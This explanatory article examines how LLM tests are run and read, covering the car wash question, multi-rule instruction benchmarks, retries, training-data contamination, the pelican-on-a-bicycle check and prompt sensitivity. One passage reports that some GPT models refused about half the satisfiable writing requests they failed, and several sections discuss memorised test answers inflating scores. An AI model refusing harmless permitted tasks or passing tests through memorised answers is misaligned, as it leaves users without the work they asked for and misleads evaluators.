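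Wunderlich's employer, Opper, sells developers access to models, and tools for adding examples and context to their prompts. His page recommends adding context to reduce such failures, but his evidence for Opper's tools comes from a different experiment on building agents. Readers can download the full data and check the counts, so the commercial interest casts more doubt on the advice than on the scores.

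For a human baseline, Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, asked 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and 71.5 per cent chose to drive. The margin of error is only about one percentage point if the respondents resemble a random sample. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which was right in seven runs out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5's true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent, and each person apparently answered only once, so the human figure doesn't measure how reliable individuals are. It's unknown whether 71.5 per cent of people would always get it right or most people would get it right most of the time.

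### Forced choice, reasoning mode and ambiguity

Wunderlich required every model to choose "walk" or "drive" and to fill in a field with its reasoning. This makes scoring simple, since no verifier has to interpret a paragraph of advice, but it also means models can't ask where the car is. The right word gets full marks, whatever the reasoning. Sonar Pro, which was right in four runs out of ten, chose to drive because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

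A model could even get ten out of ten by always choosing to drive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *The Model Says Walk* by pairing questions. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk there, so a model that takes into account why the car is needed should change its answer. They wrote 100 such pairs about everyday decisions and ran each version seven times on ten models, again with a forced choice. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Wunderlich's five perfect scorers, was right almost every time when the hidden requirement applied. When it didn't apply, the model still answered as if it did in 18 per cent of runs, compared with about 10 per cent for human raters.

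A different objection is that the failing models didn't reason before answering. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the company's scientist Chris Hay says that they are typically small models or ones with "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, so his test doesn't systematically compare models with and without a reasoning mode. The one good comparison in his data is between two versions of Grok 4.1, where the reasoning version was right eight times out of ten and the non-reasoning version never. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model with no reasoning mode, was right every time. Reasoning probably helps, but on this evidence it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

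*The Carwash Test*, another informal trial, does record the reasoning setting, but runs each configuration only once on a given date. Its stated reason is that most products use a model's first answer and never ask again. That is true for any one user, but different users get different first answers, and a single run can't estimate the share of users who get a good one.

*The Carwash Test, Part II* counted 21 failures in 51 runs in May 2026. Four of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word with thinking disabled, which would be very unlikely if they had sampled independently. Perhaps the same model or a stored reply produced all four answers, in which case they should count as one failure.

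Another problem for the question's defenders is that its wording doesn't specify where the car is. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Wunderlich replies that the car is at home. That is a natural assumption, but a listener might reason that nobody would ask such a question unless the car were already at the car wash.

Jo's experiment suggests that ambiguity explains only a small part of the failures. When the prompt specified that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs. Li and colleagues also kept only questions for which at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer. One of these was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to one's car, and on average models recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time.

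Ambiguity may also explain some of the human errors, as may haste, since Wunderlich says the participants had "two buttons and no time to think". On Li and colleagues' questions, trained and paid raters chose the action that the hidden requirement called for 96.5 per cent of the time. That figure is inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose which questions to keep, but it shows that human reliability, too, depends on the conditions.

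### One question or many

Ten runs of the car wash question measure reliability on the car wash question. To learn how often a model overlooks requirements of this kind, a tester has to sample new questions. If a test has *m* questions and runs each one *r* times, the variance of the average score is

variance = *B*/*m* + *W*/(*m* × *r*)

Here *B* is how much the success rate varies from question to question, and *W* is how much the result varies between runs of the same question. Extra runs reduce only the second term, so with a single question, *B* stays at full size however often the tester repeats that question.

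SimpleBench is a set of trick questions that people find fairly easy. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 213 multiple-choice questions, and each model answers every question five times. If a model scores 60 per cent because it always gets the same 60 per cent of the questions right, the margin of error is about 6.6 percentage points, the same as for one run of each question. Treating the 1,065 answers as independent would give a margin of 2.9 points, which is far too small.

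Claude Opus 4.6's results varied greatly with the choice of questions. It was right in all ten runs of the original question and in nearly all runs of Li and colleagues' 100 questions with a hidden requirement. But when Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested it on 1,145 new questions inspired by the car wash, it avoided the trap in only 44.5 per cent of them. A typical question hides an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers and logistics. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent.

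These figures don't contradict one another. Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong reasoning model had failed, a form of selection that crowd-run checks share. They say their benchmark isn't meant to estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. A model also had to object to the premise, which is harder than choosing between two buttons.

In a broader test with free-form answers, Li and colleagues asked 14 models 142 questions with a hidden requirement, ten times each. The models averaged 84.2 per cent overall, but 61.5 per cent on questions that, like the viral car wash question, require an object to be present. Their averages for other kinds of requirement ranged from 82 to 93 per cent. The viral question is therefore of an unusually difficult kind, and its results are a poor guide to performance on the others.

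Li and colleagues put little weight on the share of questions that a model gets right all ten times, because it depends on both reasoning and the stability of sampling. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time on every question would get only 35 per cent of them right all ten times. Wunderlich's "5 of 53" is a score of this kind, so the 20 per cent figure is a better guide to the typical success rate.

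### Meeting every rule in one answer

A haiku also requires all three lines to have the right number of syllables. If a model gets each line right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all three right in 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, of its poems.

If a model gets 95 per cent of lines right, the share of correct haiku depends on how the errors are spread across poems. It would be 95 per cent if errors always occurred together, so that a poem had either no bad lines or three, and 85 per cent if no poem had more than one bad line. This gap is small with three lines but grows with more rules. At 95 per cent per rule, a model would meet all of eight independent rules 66 per cent of the time, and all of twelve 54 per cent of the time. To meet all eight in 90 per cent of its answers, it would need a success rate of 98.7 per cent on each.

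Mariya Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, published in August 2026, is the largest test of this effect. Each prompt combines 1 to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. One prompt requires a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" included. Fifteen models answered each of several thousand prompts once, at a temperature of zero, whereas Wunderlich used fewer questions and repeated them.

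With one rule, the models succeeded about 71 per cent of the time. With eight, they met 41 per cent of the individual rules but satisfied only 5.7 per cent of the full requests. With twelve, the share of full successes was 1.4 per cent. The figures below cover requests of all sizes:

| Model | Single rules met | Full requests met | Rules at which full success fell below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
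| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 1 |

Vasileva concludes that models stop following instructions reliably beyond five or six rules. That limit fits the two strongest models but is too high for the others, since 12 of the 15 already failed more than half of their requests with three rules or fewer. Stronger models have appeared since, so the limits are probably higher now.

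Some rules were much harder than others. Across all the requests, models avoided a forbidden word 90 per cent of the time and included required words 80 per cent of the time. They met rules that depend on exact counting, such as writing a set number of words or characters, no more than 15 per cent of the time. They obeyed a ban on a particular letter 51 per cent of the time, and when they broke it by accident, they usually did so in the first fifth of the response.

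### Why the average rate predicts too little

With eight rules per request, models met 41 per cent of the individual rules and satisfied all eight in 5.7 per cent of requests. That is about 70 times the 0.08 per cent (0.41⁸) expected if each rule had an independent 41 per cent chance of being met.

The prediction fails mainly because 41 per cent is an average over very different models. If one model met 80 per cent of rules and another met 2 per cent, their average would also be 41 per cent. The stronger one would satisfy all eight rules 17 per cent of the time and the weaker one practically never, so together they would satisfy 8.4 per cent of requests. Raising a rate to the eighth power shrinks low rates far more than high ones, so one good model can satisfy more requests in full than many mediocre ones combined.

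Vasileva gives each model's single-rule rate at eight rules, from 12.1 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80.2 per cent for GPT-5.5. Raising each rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives 1.5 per cent, about three-quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. That is nearly 20 times the naive prediction but well below 5.7 per cent.

Differences in difficulty between rules can explain the rest only if rules of similar difficulty tend to appear together. Suppose half of all rules are trivial and half impossible, and each request contains two drawn at random. A quarter of the requests will contain two trivial rules, so the success rate will be 25 per cent, which matches the prediction of 0.5². It would rise to 50 per cent only if trivial rules always came with other trivial rules. Something like this may happen in Vasileva's prompts, because her software rejected about 82 per cent of random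 eight-rule combinations as impossible to satisfy, and the remaining combinations aren't a random mixture.

Failures also cluster within a response. An answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count, and a refusal can break nearly every rule. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed a request that could be satisfied, they refused it about half the time. When failures are concentrated in some responses, fewer are left for the others, so full successes are more common than the average pass rate per rule suggests.

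Vasileva calls the failures nearly independent because the correlation between two rules averaged only 0.067, where 0 means no relationship. But even small correlations add up across the 28 pairs that eight rules make. In a simple statistical model where every pair has this correlation, a language model that meets each rule 41 per cent of the time would meet all eight 0.5 per cent of the time, six times as often as under full independence.

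Her comparison with an independent baseline has a more basic problem. She multiplied the average success rates of the rules in each prompt and found that models beat this prediction by 26 percentage points even when there was only one rule, so dependence between rules can't explain the gap. The baseline is probably too low because the averages include harder requests with many rules. This doesn't affect the observed success rates, but it weakens the claim that multiplication alone explains them.

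### DeepSeek's identical scores

DeepSeek V4 Pro met 22.4 per cent of individual rules and met every rule in 22.4 per cent of requests. If both averages gave each request the same weight, the two figures could match only if every answer met either all its rules or none. Vasileva thinks something close to this happened because of how she extracted the answers. Models had to put the final text between two markers. When the markers were missing, as in about 27 per cent of DeepSeek's responses, the verifiers checked the whole output, including any working, and many rules failed together.

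Missing responses can't be the explanation, since only 6 of DeepSeek's 4,527 calls returned nothing usable. DeepSeek failed 77.6 per cent of the full requests, and responses without markers would make up at most about a third of those failures, even if every one of them failed. The other failed responses would also have had to break every one of their rules, including easy ones such as avoiding a particular word. But Vasileva attributes DeepSeek's remaining single-rule score at twelve rules, about 12 per cent, to those easy rules.

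A likelier explanation is that the two totals weight requests differently. The full-request score counts every request equally, while the single-rule score counts a twelve-rule request twelve times as much as a one-rule request. If a model meets the only rule in one request and one of the eight rules in another, it has satisfied 50 per cent of the requests but only 22 per cent of the rules (2 of 9). DeepSeek's single-rule rate fell from 81 per cent with one rule to 12 per cent with eight, so the long requests lowered that total disproportionately. If so, the match at 22.4 is largely a coincidence.

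Truncated answers probably lowered both scores. The output limit was 4,096 tokens for every model except Claude 4.7 Opus, which got 16,384 because it reasons at length. That change alone lifted Claude from tenth place to second. DeepSeek also reasons at length but kept the smaller limit in the main comparison. With a higher limit in a later experiment, its score fell below half at five rules instead of three. Its rank therefore reflects the token limit as much as its ability to follow instructions.

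### Trying again

Retries would be an easy remedy if each attempt were independent. A model that satisfies a request with probability *p* would succeed at least once in five attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

which turns a success rate of 20 per cent into 67 per cent. Vasileva tried this with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick. At best, five attempts raised their success rates by 22 to 24 percentage points, while the formula predicted gains of 51 to 54. The five texts were nearly always different, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. A success rate of 20 per cent can mean that a model has a one-in-five chance on every request, or that it always satisfies one request in five and never the others. In the second case, a retry is a waste of time.

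A model's average success rate can rise even as the share of prompts it gets right at least once in repeated runs falls. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on mathematics and ran it 32 times on each prompt in IFEval, a benchmark of checkable writing instructions. Its average success rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than before the training, but the share of prompts it got right at least once was 9.8 points lower. A tester who ran each prompt once would have seen only the improvement. Many prompts that the model had got right only some of the time had become prompts that it always got right or always got wrong.

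## Memorised questions and answers

Repeated runs show how often a model gets a question right, but not how. A model that says "strawberry" has three r's in 100 out of 100 runs may count the letters every time, or it may have learned the answer from its training data.

Contamination therefore makes a famous question less informative. Suppose that, before the strawberry question spread, models that could count letters answered it correctly 95 per cent of the time, and models that couldn't did so 20 per cent of the time. A tester who was 50 per cent sure that a model could count would be 83 per cent sure after seeing a correct answer. Once the answer is all over the web, models that can't count may also be right 95 per cent of the time, in which case a correct answer leaves the tester still 50 per cent sure.

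Test questions can enter a model's training data without anyone cheating, because forum threads, news articles and research papers print them, usually with the answers, and developers collect training text from the web. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends that testers treat any question a web crawler can reach as compromised.

The same pages also print the wrong answer, so a model could learn that too. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* prints working in which the model spells out "strawberry" with all three r's and says in the same sentence that it has two. The model may have memorised this famous mistake, but models made it before it was famous, so the model could also have made it independently.

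### Memory, practice and method

A model can answer correctly because it has memorised the answer, had a lot of practice on the same type of question, or learned a general method. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define memorisation as reproducing text almost exactly, which usually works only if the question hardly changes. They distinguish contamination by the test questions from task contamination, where the training data contains other examples of the task. For example, they compare a model that has seen three school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still need to reason to answer its fourth question, while the second may only need to apply a familiar pattern to answer its 10,001st.

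Practice on letter counting would be very cheap to provide, since a short program can write 10,000 examples with correct answers. A model trained on them would have a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one. Changing the strawberry question step by step can help to separate the possibilities:

| Question | Correct answer | Memorised answer only | Practice on letter counting | General method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
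| r's in "strawberry" | 3 | Right | Right | Right |
| r's in "refrigerator" | 4 | Probably wrong | Mostly right | Right |
| r's in the made-up word "brorrimar" | 4 | Probably wrong | Often right | Right |
| r's in "strawberry" that aren't next to another r | 1 | Probably wrong | Often wrong | Right |

The new questions should have a different answer from the famous one. Otherwise, a model that answers "three" to anything resembling the strawberry question will pass. Real models also don't fit the table neatly. With enough practice on made-up words, a model may well learn a general method for counting letters, but it can still make mistakes on a rule that takes more steps. A tester should therefore try the changed rule on several ordinary words as well, to find out whether the model has trouble with the rule or only with "strawberry".

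### Raspberry and waspbewwy

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind while preparing *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, a study of AI shopping agents. They asked six models five letter-counting questions, each 100 times with reasoning mode off and 100 times with it on. One question was about "raspberry", whose answer they thought models might have memorised. Another was about "waspbewwy", which is "raspberry" with every r changed to w. The fifth question, which is not in the table, was how many w's are in "raspberry", and every model correctly answered zero every time.

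| Correct out of 100, reasoning off | r's in "raspberry" (3) | w's in "waspbewwy" (3) | s's in "laspbelly" (1) | b's in "baspbebbby" (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95 | 0 | 99 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 9 | 5 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 98 | 9 | 63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

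GPT-5.4 seems to have some ability to count letters in made-up words, but particular trouble with "waspbewwy". It counted the five b's in "baspbebbby" correctly 90 times, and it can't have memorised that answer from the web. Its fall from 95 on "raspberry" to 0 on "waspbewwy" does look like memorisation, since the w's are in the same positions as the r's and a model that counted letters should find the two words about equally hard. But it can't have been repeating "three" from "raspberry", because that would have been correct. As with the car wash question, repeating one item a hundred times is a poor test of how a model handles other items of its kind.

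With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 scored 100 on every question, and only GPT-5.4-mini missed any, with 19 misses for "waspbewwy" and one for "baspbebbby". A model can therefore have a method that works on new words and still fail on them when it has to answer immediately. A tester who ran "waspbewwy" only with reasoning off would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.4 had no such method.

The Claude models' perfect scores should be treated with some caution. With the reasoning mode off, they still wrote out their working, spelling out the word in their visible replies in 87 and 100 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.4 did so in about 5 per cent. The marking program looked for an accepted answer such as "3" or "three". If it searched the whole visible reply, a numbered list of letters would have passed even if the total after it was wrong.

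### What the strawberry screenshots can show

The appendix to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* argues that models are better at recalling the answer to the well-known question of how many r's are in "strawberry" than at counting letters. Its evidence is screenshots from 16 November 2025, which show versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini each failing on a variant of the question. Gemini's variant added an extra r to "strawberry" and a distracting remark in brackets. Other examples used misspelled words and a made-up word.

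The researchers say they selected these examples from a few attempts and that such examples weren't hard to find. They don't report how many variants the models got right, so the screenshots can't show how common such failures are. Halimeh and colleagues' counts are much better evidence of that, at least for the few words they tested.

A second set of screenshots, from 7 January 2026, appears under the heading "Are models explicitly trained on the strawberry question?" and is captioned as evidence that they are. This claim is much harder to support with a screenshot, which shows what a model wrote but not where it learned it. A model could give the same answer, "three", because its developer deliberately added the question to the training data, because the data included hundreds of web pages about the joke, or because the model had general practice in counting letters. To settle the question,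 someone would have to search the training data, or the developer would have to disclose whether the question was added.

A correct answer can also be luck. The same researchers trained two small models, one of them with spelling information built into its tokens, and gave each the unfinished sentence "The number of times the letter R occurs in strawberry is". The ordinary model continued with 2 and the modified one with 3, which is correct. The modified model probably hadn't memorised the answer, because its training text dates from 2023, before the question became famous. On 2,450 counting questions about various words, the modification clearly helped, raising accuracy from 12.6 to 27.4 per cent, but the modified model still got nearly three-quarters of them wrong.

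### Near copies in the training data

Some developers publish their training data, which lets outsiders look for test questions in it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for exact copies of benchmark questions and for semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words. "How many r's are in strawberry?" and "Count the letter r in the word strawberry" would be semantic duplicates.

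Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. Developers filter their training data mostly by looking for long stretches of identical text. No single method that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicate pairs they had found. One common filter checks for 13 identical words in a row, so it could not catch even an exact copy of the strawberry question, which has only about six words.

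In the same study, Spiesberger and colleagues tested how these duplicates affect scores by training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both those questions and the unseen half, but its score on a related benchmark stayed flat. They call this shallow generalisation because the model improved at MuSR without improving at reasoning in general. Even when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate, scores on the unseen questions rose by 10 to 11 points.

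The comparison with the related benchmark is weaker evidence than it seems, because Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent there when guessing would give about 24. The questions may have been too hard for any improvement to show. The gain on unseen questions is better established. If training on some letter-counting questions improves the answers to others, a model that succeeds on a new word may still be relying on practice at the task, even though it can't have memorised the answer. Follow-up tests can check for this better by changing the rule than by changing the word.

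### Pelicans on bicycles

When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders have to test close variants of a famous question instead of searching the data for it. The most thorough example involves a drawing test by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who asks each major new model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is an image format written as code, so a language model can produce it as text. The test is so well known that readers keep asking him whether AI companies train for it.

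In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) answered that the labs would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would try other creatures on other vehicles, and a sudden drop in quality would show that the lab had trained for the test. He also quoted a denial from Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee: "we do not hill climb on svg art". (To hill climb on a test is to keep adjusting a model to raise its score.) Willison joked that his real plan was to trick labs into devoting vast resources to cheating until one of them gave him a great pelican.

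Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, carried out the check by combining eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models from different companies drew each of the 48 combinations three times, which made 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

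Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. A pelican on a bicycle may simply be hard to draw, though, so a company could train for it and still get a low score. Castillo therefore used a regression that in effect splits each score into parts:

score = company's general level + difficulty of the combination + company's extra for pelicans + company's extra for bicycles + company's extra for pelicans on bicycles

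A company that had trained for Willison's test should have large extras. The seven extras for pelicans ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, all well within chance. The largest extra for the exact combination was GLM-5.2's +0.35, which could also be chance (p = 0.12). Of the 21 extras, only Gemini 3.5 Flash's +0.27 for bicycles reached the usual threshold of significance. But if no company had trained for anything and the tests were independent, at least one of the 21 would still reach it about 66 per cent of the time.

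Castillo concludes that there is little evidence of such training, at least of any obvious kind. His experiment could miss a small effect, since the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. It would also miss training on drawing SVG images in general, which he says Google does openly. This resembles training a model to count letters in general instead of training it on the "strawberry" question. Whether it counts as cheating depends on whether the tester cares about drawing or about something broader.

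Another gap, which Castillo doesn't discuss, is that the regression compares each company with the average company. If all seven had trained on pelicans equally, the effect would be counted as part of the "difficulty of the combination". Only the poor raw rankings are evidence against this, and their weight depends on how hard one thinks a pelican is to draw. Still, a pelican on a bicycle would have to be very hard to draw for the combination to rank 42nd of 48 after seven companies had trained on it.

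The judging is another weak point. A single model gave all the scores, Castillo didn't check whether it would give the same ratings twice, and it comes from the same family as one of the models being judged. Random or unreliable ratings would be the bigger problem, since they could hide a real difference. A bias towards one company's style would matter little, because it would raise that company's scores for all 48 combinations.

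Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. In all 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle, the pelican faced right, and none of the other 47 combinations always faced the same way. He isn't surprised that one combination did, but it was the one suspected of being memorised. However, a heron on a bicycle faced right in 19 of 21 drawings. If the true rate for pelicans were also about 90 per cent, all 21 would face right about 11 per cent of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence of memorisation. Willison (2026) called the study excellent and said his own spot checks with other animals had been nowhere near as diligent.

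### When memory produces the wrong answer

Memorisation can also lower a score. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles and made small edits to each until the answer was obvious. In one original puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one from open to closed or the reverse, and so on. At the end, the ten lockers whose numbers are perfect squares are open. In the edited version, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers are open. A Gemini model answered ten to both versions.

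All ten models did worse on the easy versions. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original puzzles | Edited puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |

Four people also read the solutions from eight of the models and looked for traces of the original puzzles. In 22 of the 97 cases, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered wrongly by giving almost exactly the solution to the original. One of these was the Linda problem, a famous test of probability. The original describes a socially engaged woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The correct answer is bank teller, because the other option adds a condition. The edited version states that Linda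 is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. o1 explained the fallacy in the original at some length and chose bank teller.

Malek and colleagues tested whether the models were bad at the easy logic too, however it was worded. They used 64 context-shifted versions, which keep the logic of an edited puzzle but change its setting and vocabulary. One original puzzle begins with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the numbers by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two either stays the same or changes by three. For one colour to remain, the numbers of the other two must both reach zero, so their difference at the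 start must be a multiple of three. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all end up maroon. The context-shifted version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, they both switch to the third team. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off in the same way, but the wording has little in common with the chameleon puzzle.

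| Correct on the same 64 puzzles | Original | Edited | Context-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in this comparison did better on the context-shifted puzzles than on the edited ones, by 5 to 19 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the models didn't fail the edited puzzles only because they couldn't do the logic. If a model can pair off football fans but not chameleons, the chameleon wording must be interfering. But memory of the originals doesn't explain all the errors, because GPT-4o still got nearly half of the context-shifted puzzles wrong. o3 did no worse on the edited versions of these 64 puzzles than on the originals.

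The way Malek and colleagues chose the puzzles also exaggerates the gap. They instructed editors to check that large models still got an edited puzzle wrong, and to try again if the models got it right. They kept a context-shifted version only if the model that had written it could also solve it. This selection lowered the scores for edited puzzles and raised those for context-shifted ones. It is a sensible way to find puzzles that mislead models, but the percentages don't measure how often models are misled elsewhere. Solutions like o1's answer to the Linda problem are more convincing evidence of memorisation, because they repeat the old argument.

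Marking only the final answer can miss this kind of memory. On the edited chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it did so by working through remainders, as the original puzzle requires, and never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. GPT-4o's answer of "three" for the misspelt "strawberrry", which has four r's, could also come from memory, although it could equally be an ordinary miscount.

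### Fresh and private questions

The simplest safeguard for letter counting is to generate new questions. There are about 5.4 trillion strings of nine letters, so a random one is almost certainly absent from any training data, and a short program can count its letters. Malek and colleagues also generated tasks this way. When they asked models to count one character in a fairly long paragraph, o1 scored 100 per cent, GPT-4o 15 per cent and DeepSeek R1 zero, although there were only 20 questions. A tester can make such questions longer as models improve, and replace them whenever they leak. But a model may still have practised questions of the same type, so the tester should also vary the rule.

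Another safeguard is to keep the questions private. *C²LEVA* (2024) calls keeping test questions out of training data "active" prevention and renewing them "passive" prevention, and notes that renewal can make a test usable again after a leak. Privacy is hard to maintain because a tester has to send the question to the model. If a company might train on what it receives, *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* treats any question sent through the company's API as compromised for all of its models. A vibe-tester who tries the same golden prompt on every new model may be giving it to every developer. Running a downloadable model on one's own computer avoids this. For other models, a private question is most trustworthy the first time somebody uses it.

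### Checking a haiku for copying

A model may produce a haiku with perfect syllable counts by repeating one it has memorised, so a tester should compare its haiku with existing ones before giving it credit for counting. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) cites earlier work by the same researchers, who found that GPT-4 had probably memorised 41 per cent of a selection of poems from two American poetry websites. Those are published poems, many of them well known, so the figure doesn't show how many of GPT-4's own poems are copies.

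Methods for detecting copying in longer poems need adjusting for haiku. *Shaer* (2026), a study of a system that writes classical Arabic poetry, checked whether generated poems shared at least 13 consecutive words with existing ones. Only one of 3,481 generated poems shared that many with a poem in the training data. The strawberry haiku at the beginning has 13 words, so this method would catch a copy only if every word was the same.

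*ByGPT5* (2022) allows for small changes. It compares four-line poems by a measure of similarity that in effect is

similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

and counts a poem as copied if the result is above 0.7. By this standard, one version of GPT-2 had copied more than 3 per cent of its English poems. For single lines of haiku, the threshold is too low. "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine", the stock openings from the two prison haiku, have 22 matching characters out of 24 each. That gives a similarity of 0.92, though neither model need have copied the other. *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation* (2024) measures copying separately for single lines and for couplets, and a haiku tester could do the same for single lines and whole poems.

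The comparison should include any examples in the prompt. Oddi and colleagues found that beam search, a decoding method that keeps several likely continuations and picks the best, often reused words and phrases from their example haiku, which was partly why they switched to random sampling. They had also tried training models on haiku, but the models tended to memorise patterns from the training poems instead of learning the rules of composition. Their collection of Japanese haiku would be a good first place to look for copies, though a poem that isn't in it may still be copied from another source.

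## Sensitivity to wording, symbols and test settings

"How many r's are in 'brorrimar'?" and "Count the letter r in 'brorrimar'" have the same answer, four, and a model that can count letters should do equally well on both. If it doesn't, the difference is prompt sensitivity, a change in results caused by wording or format when the task stays the same. Oddi and colleagues began their Japanese prompts by telling the model that it was a haiku poet. Changing one character (人 to 語), which made it a "Japanese-language" poet instead of a "Japanese" poet, produced better haiku under the same decoding settings, although "Japanese" is more idiomatic.

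Some changes of wording alter the task, so a lower score after them is not prompt sensitivity. "How many r's in 'brorrimar' aren't next to another r?" has a different answer from a plain count of the r's. Adding "Reply with a number only" keeps the answer the same but stops the model from spelling out the word in its reply, which makes the task harder.

In counting tests, the choice of symbol can affect results. Results can also change when the prompt stays the same. The tester may have switched on a reasoning mode or a code tool, or raised the temperature. The company may have updated the model or the system prompt (the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message).

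Repeating the same prompt won't show whether a result depends on its wording. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes reruns, which test whether a result is repeatable, from rewordings, which test whether the measurement is robust. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose the top 20 genes from a table of experimental results. Each prompt could give very stable lists from run to run, yet two similar prompts led some models to lists with few genes in common. One prompt stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so the models may partly have been following instructions. It is often hard to tell whether a rewording has changed the task.

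### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, built their tests around a family puzzle. Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is one of them. If Alice has *M* sisters, each of her brothers has *M* + 1, assuming that they all share the same parents. The puzzle comes in four versions:

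| Version | Alice's siblings, in the order given | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

The researchers ran each version at least 30 times per prompt, at a temperature of 0.1. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 averaged 48 per cent, but over 60 runs of each version it solved version 4 almost every time and version 3 almost never. GPT-4o averaged 59 per cent and Claude 3 Opus 51 per cent, while most other models of that generation scored well below 40 per cent and many never answered correctly. On the harder versions, the most common answer was *M*, which leaves out Alice, so a majority vote over many runs would still be wrong.

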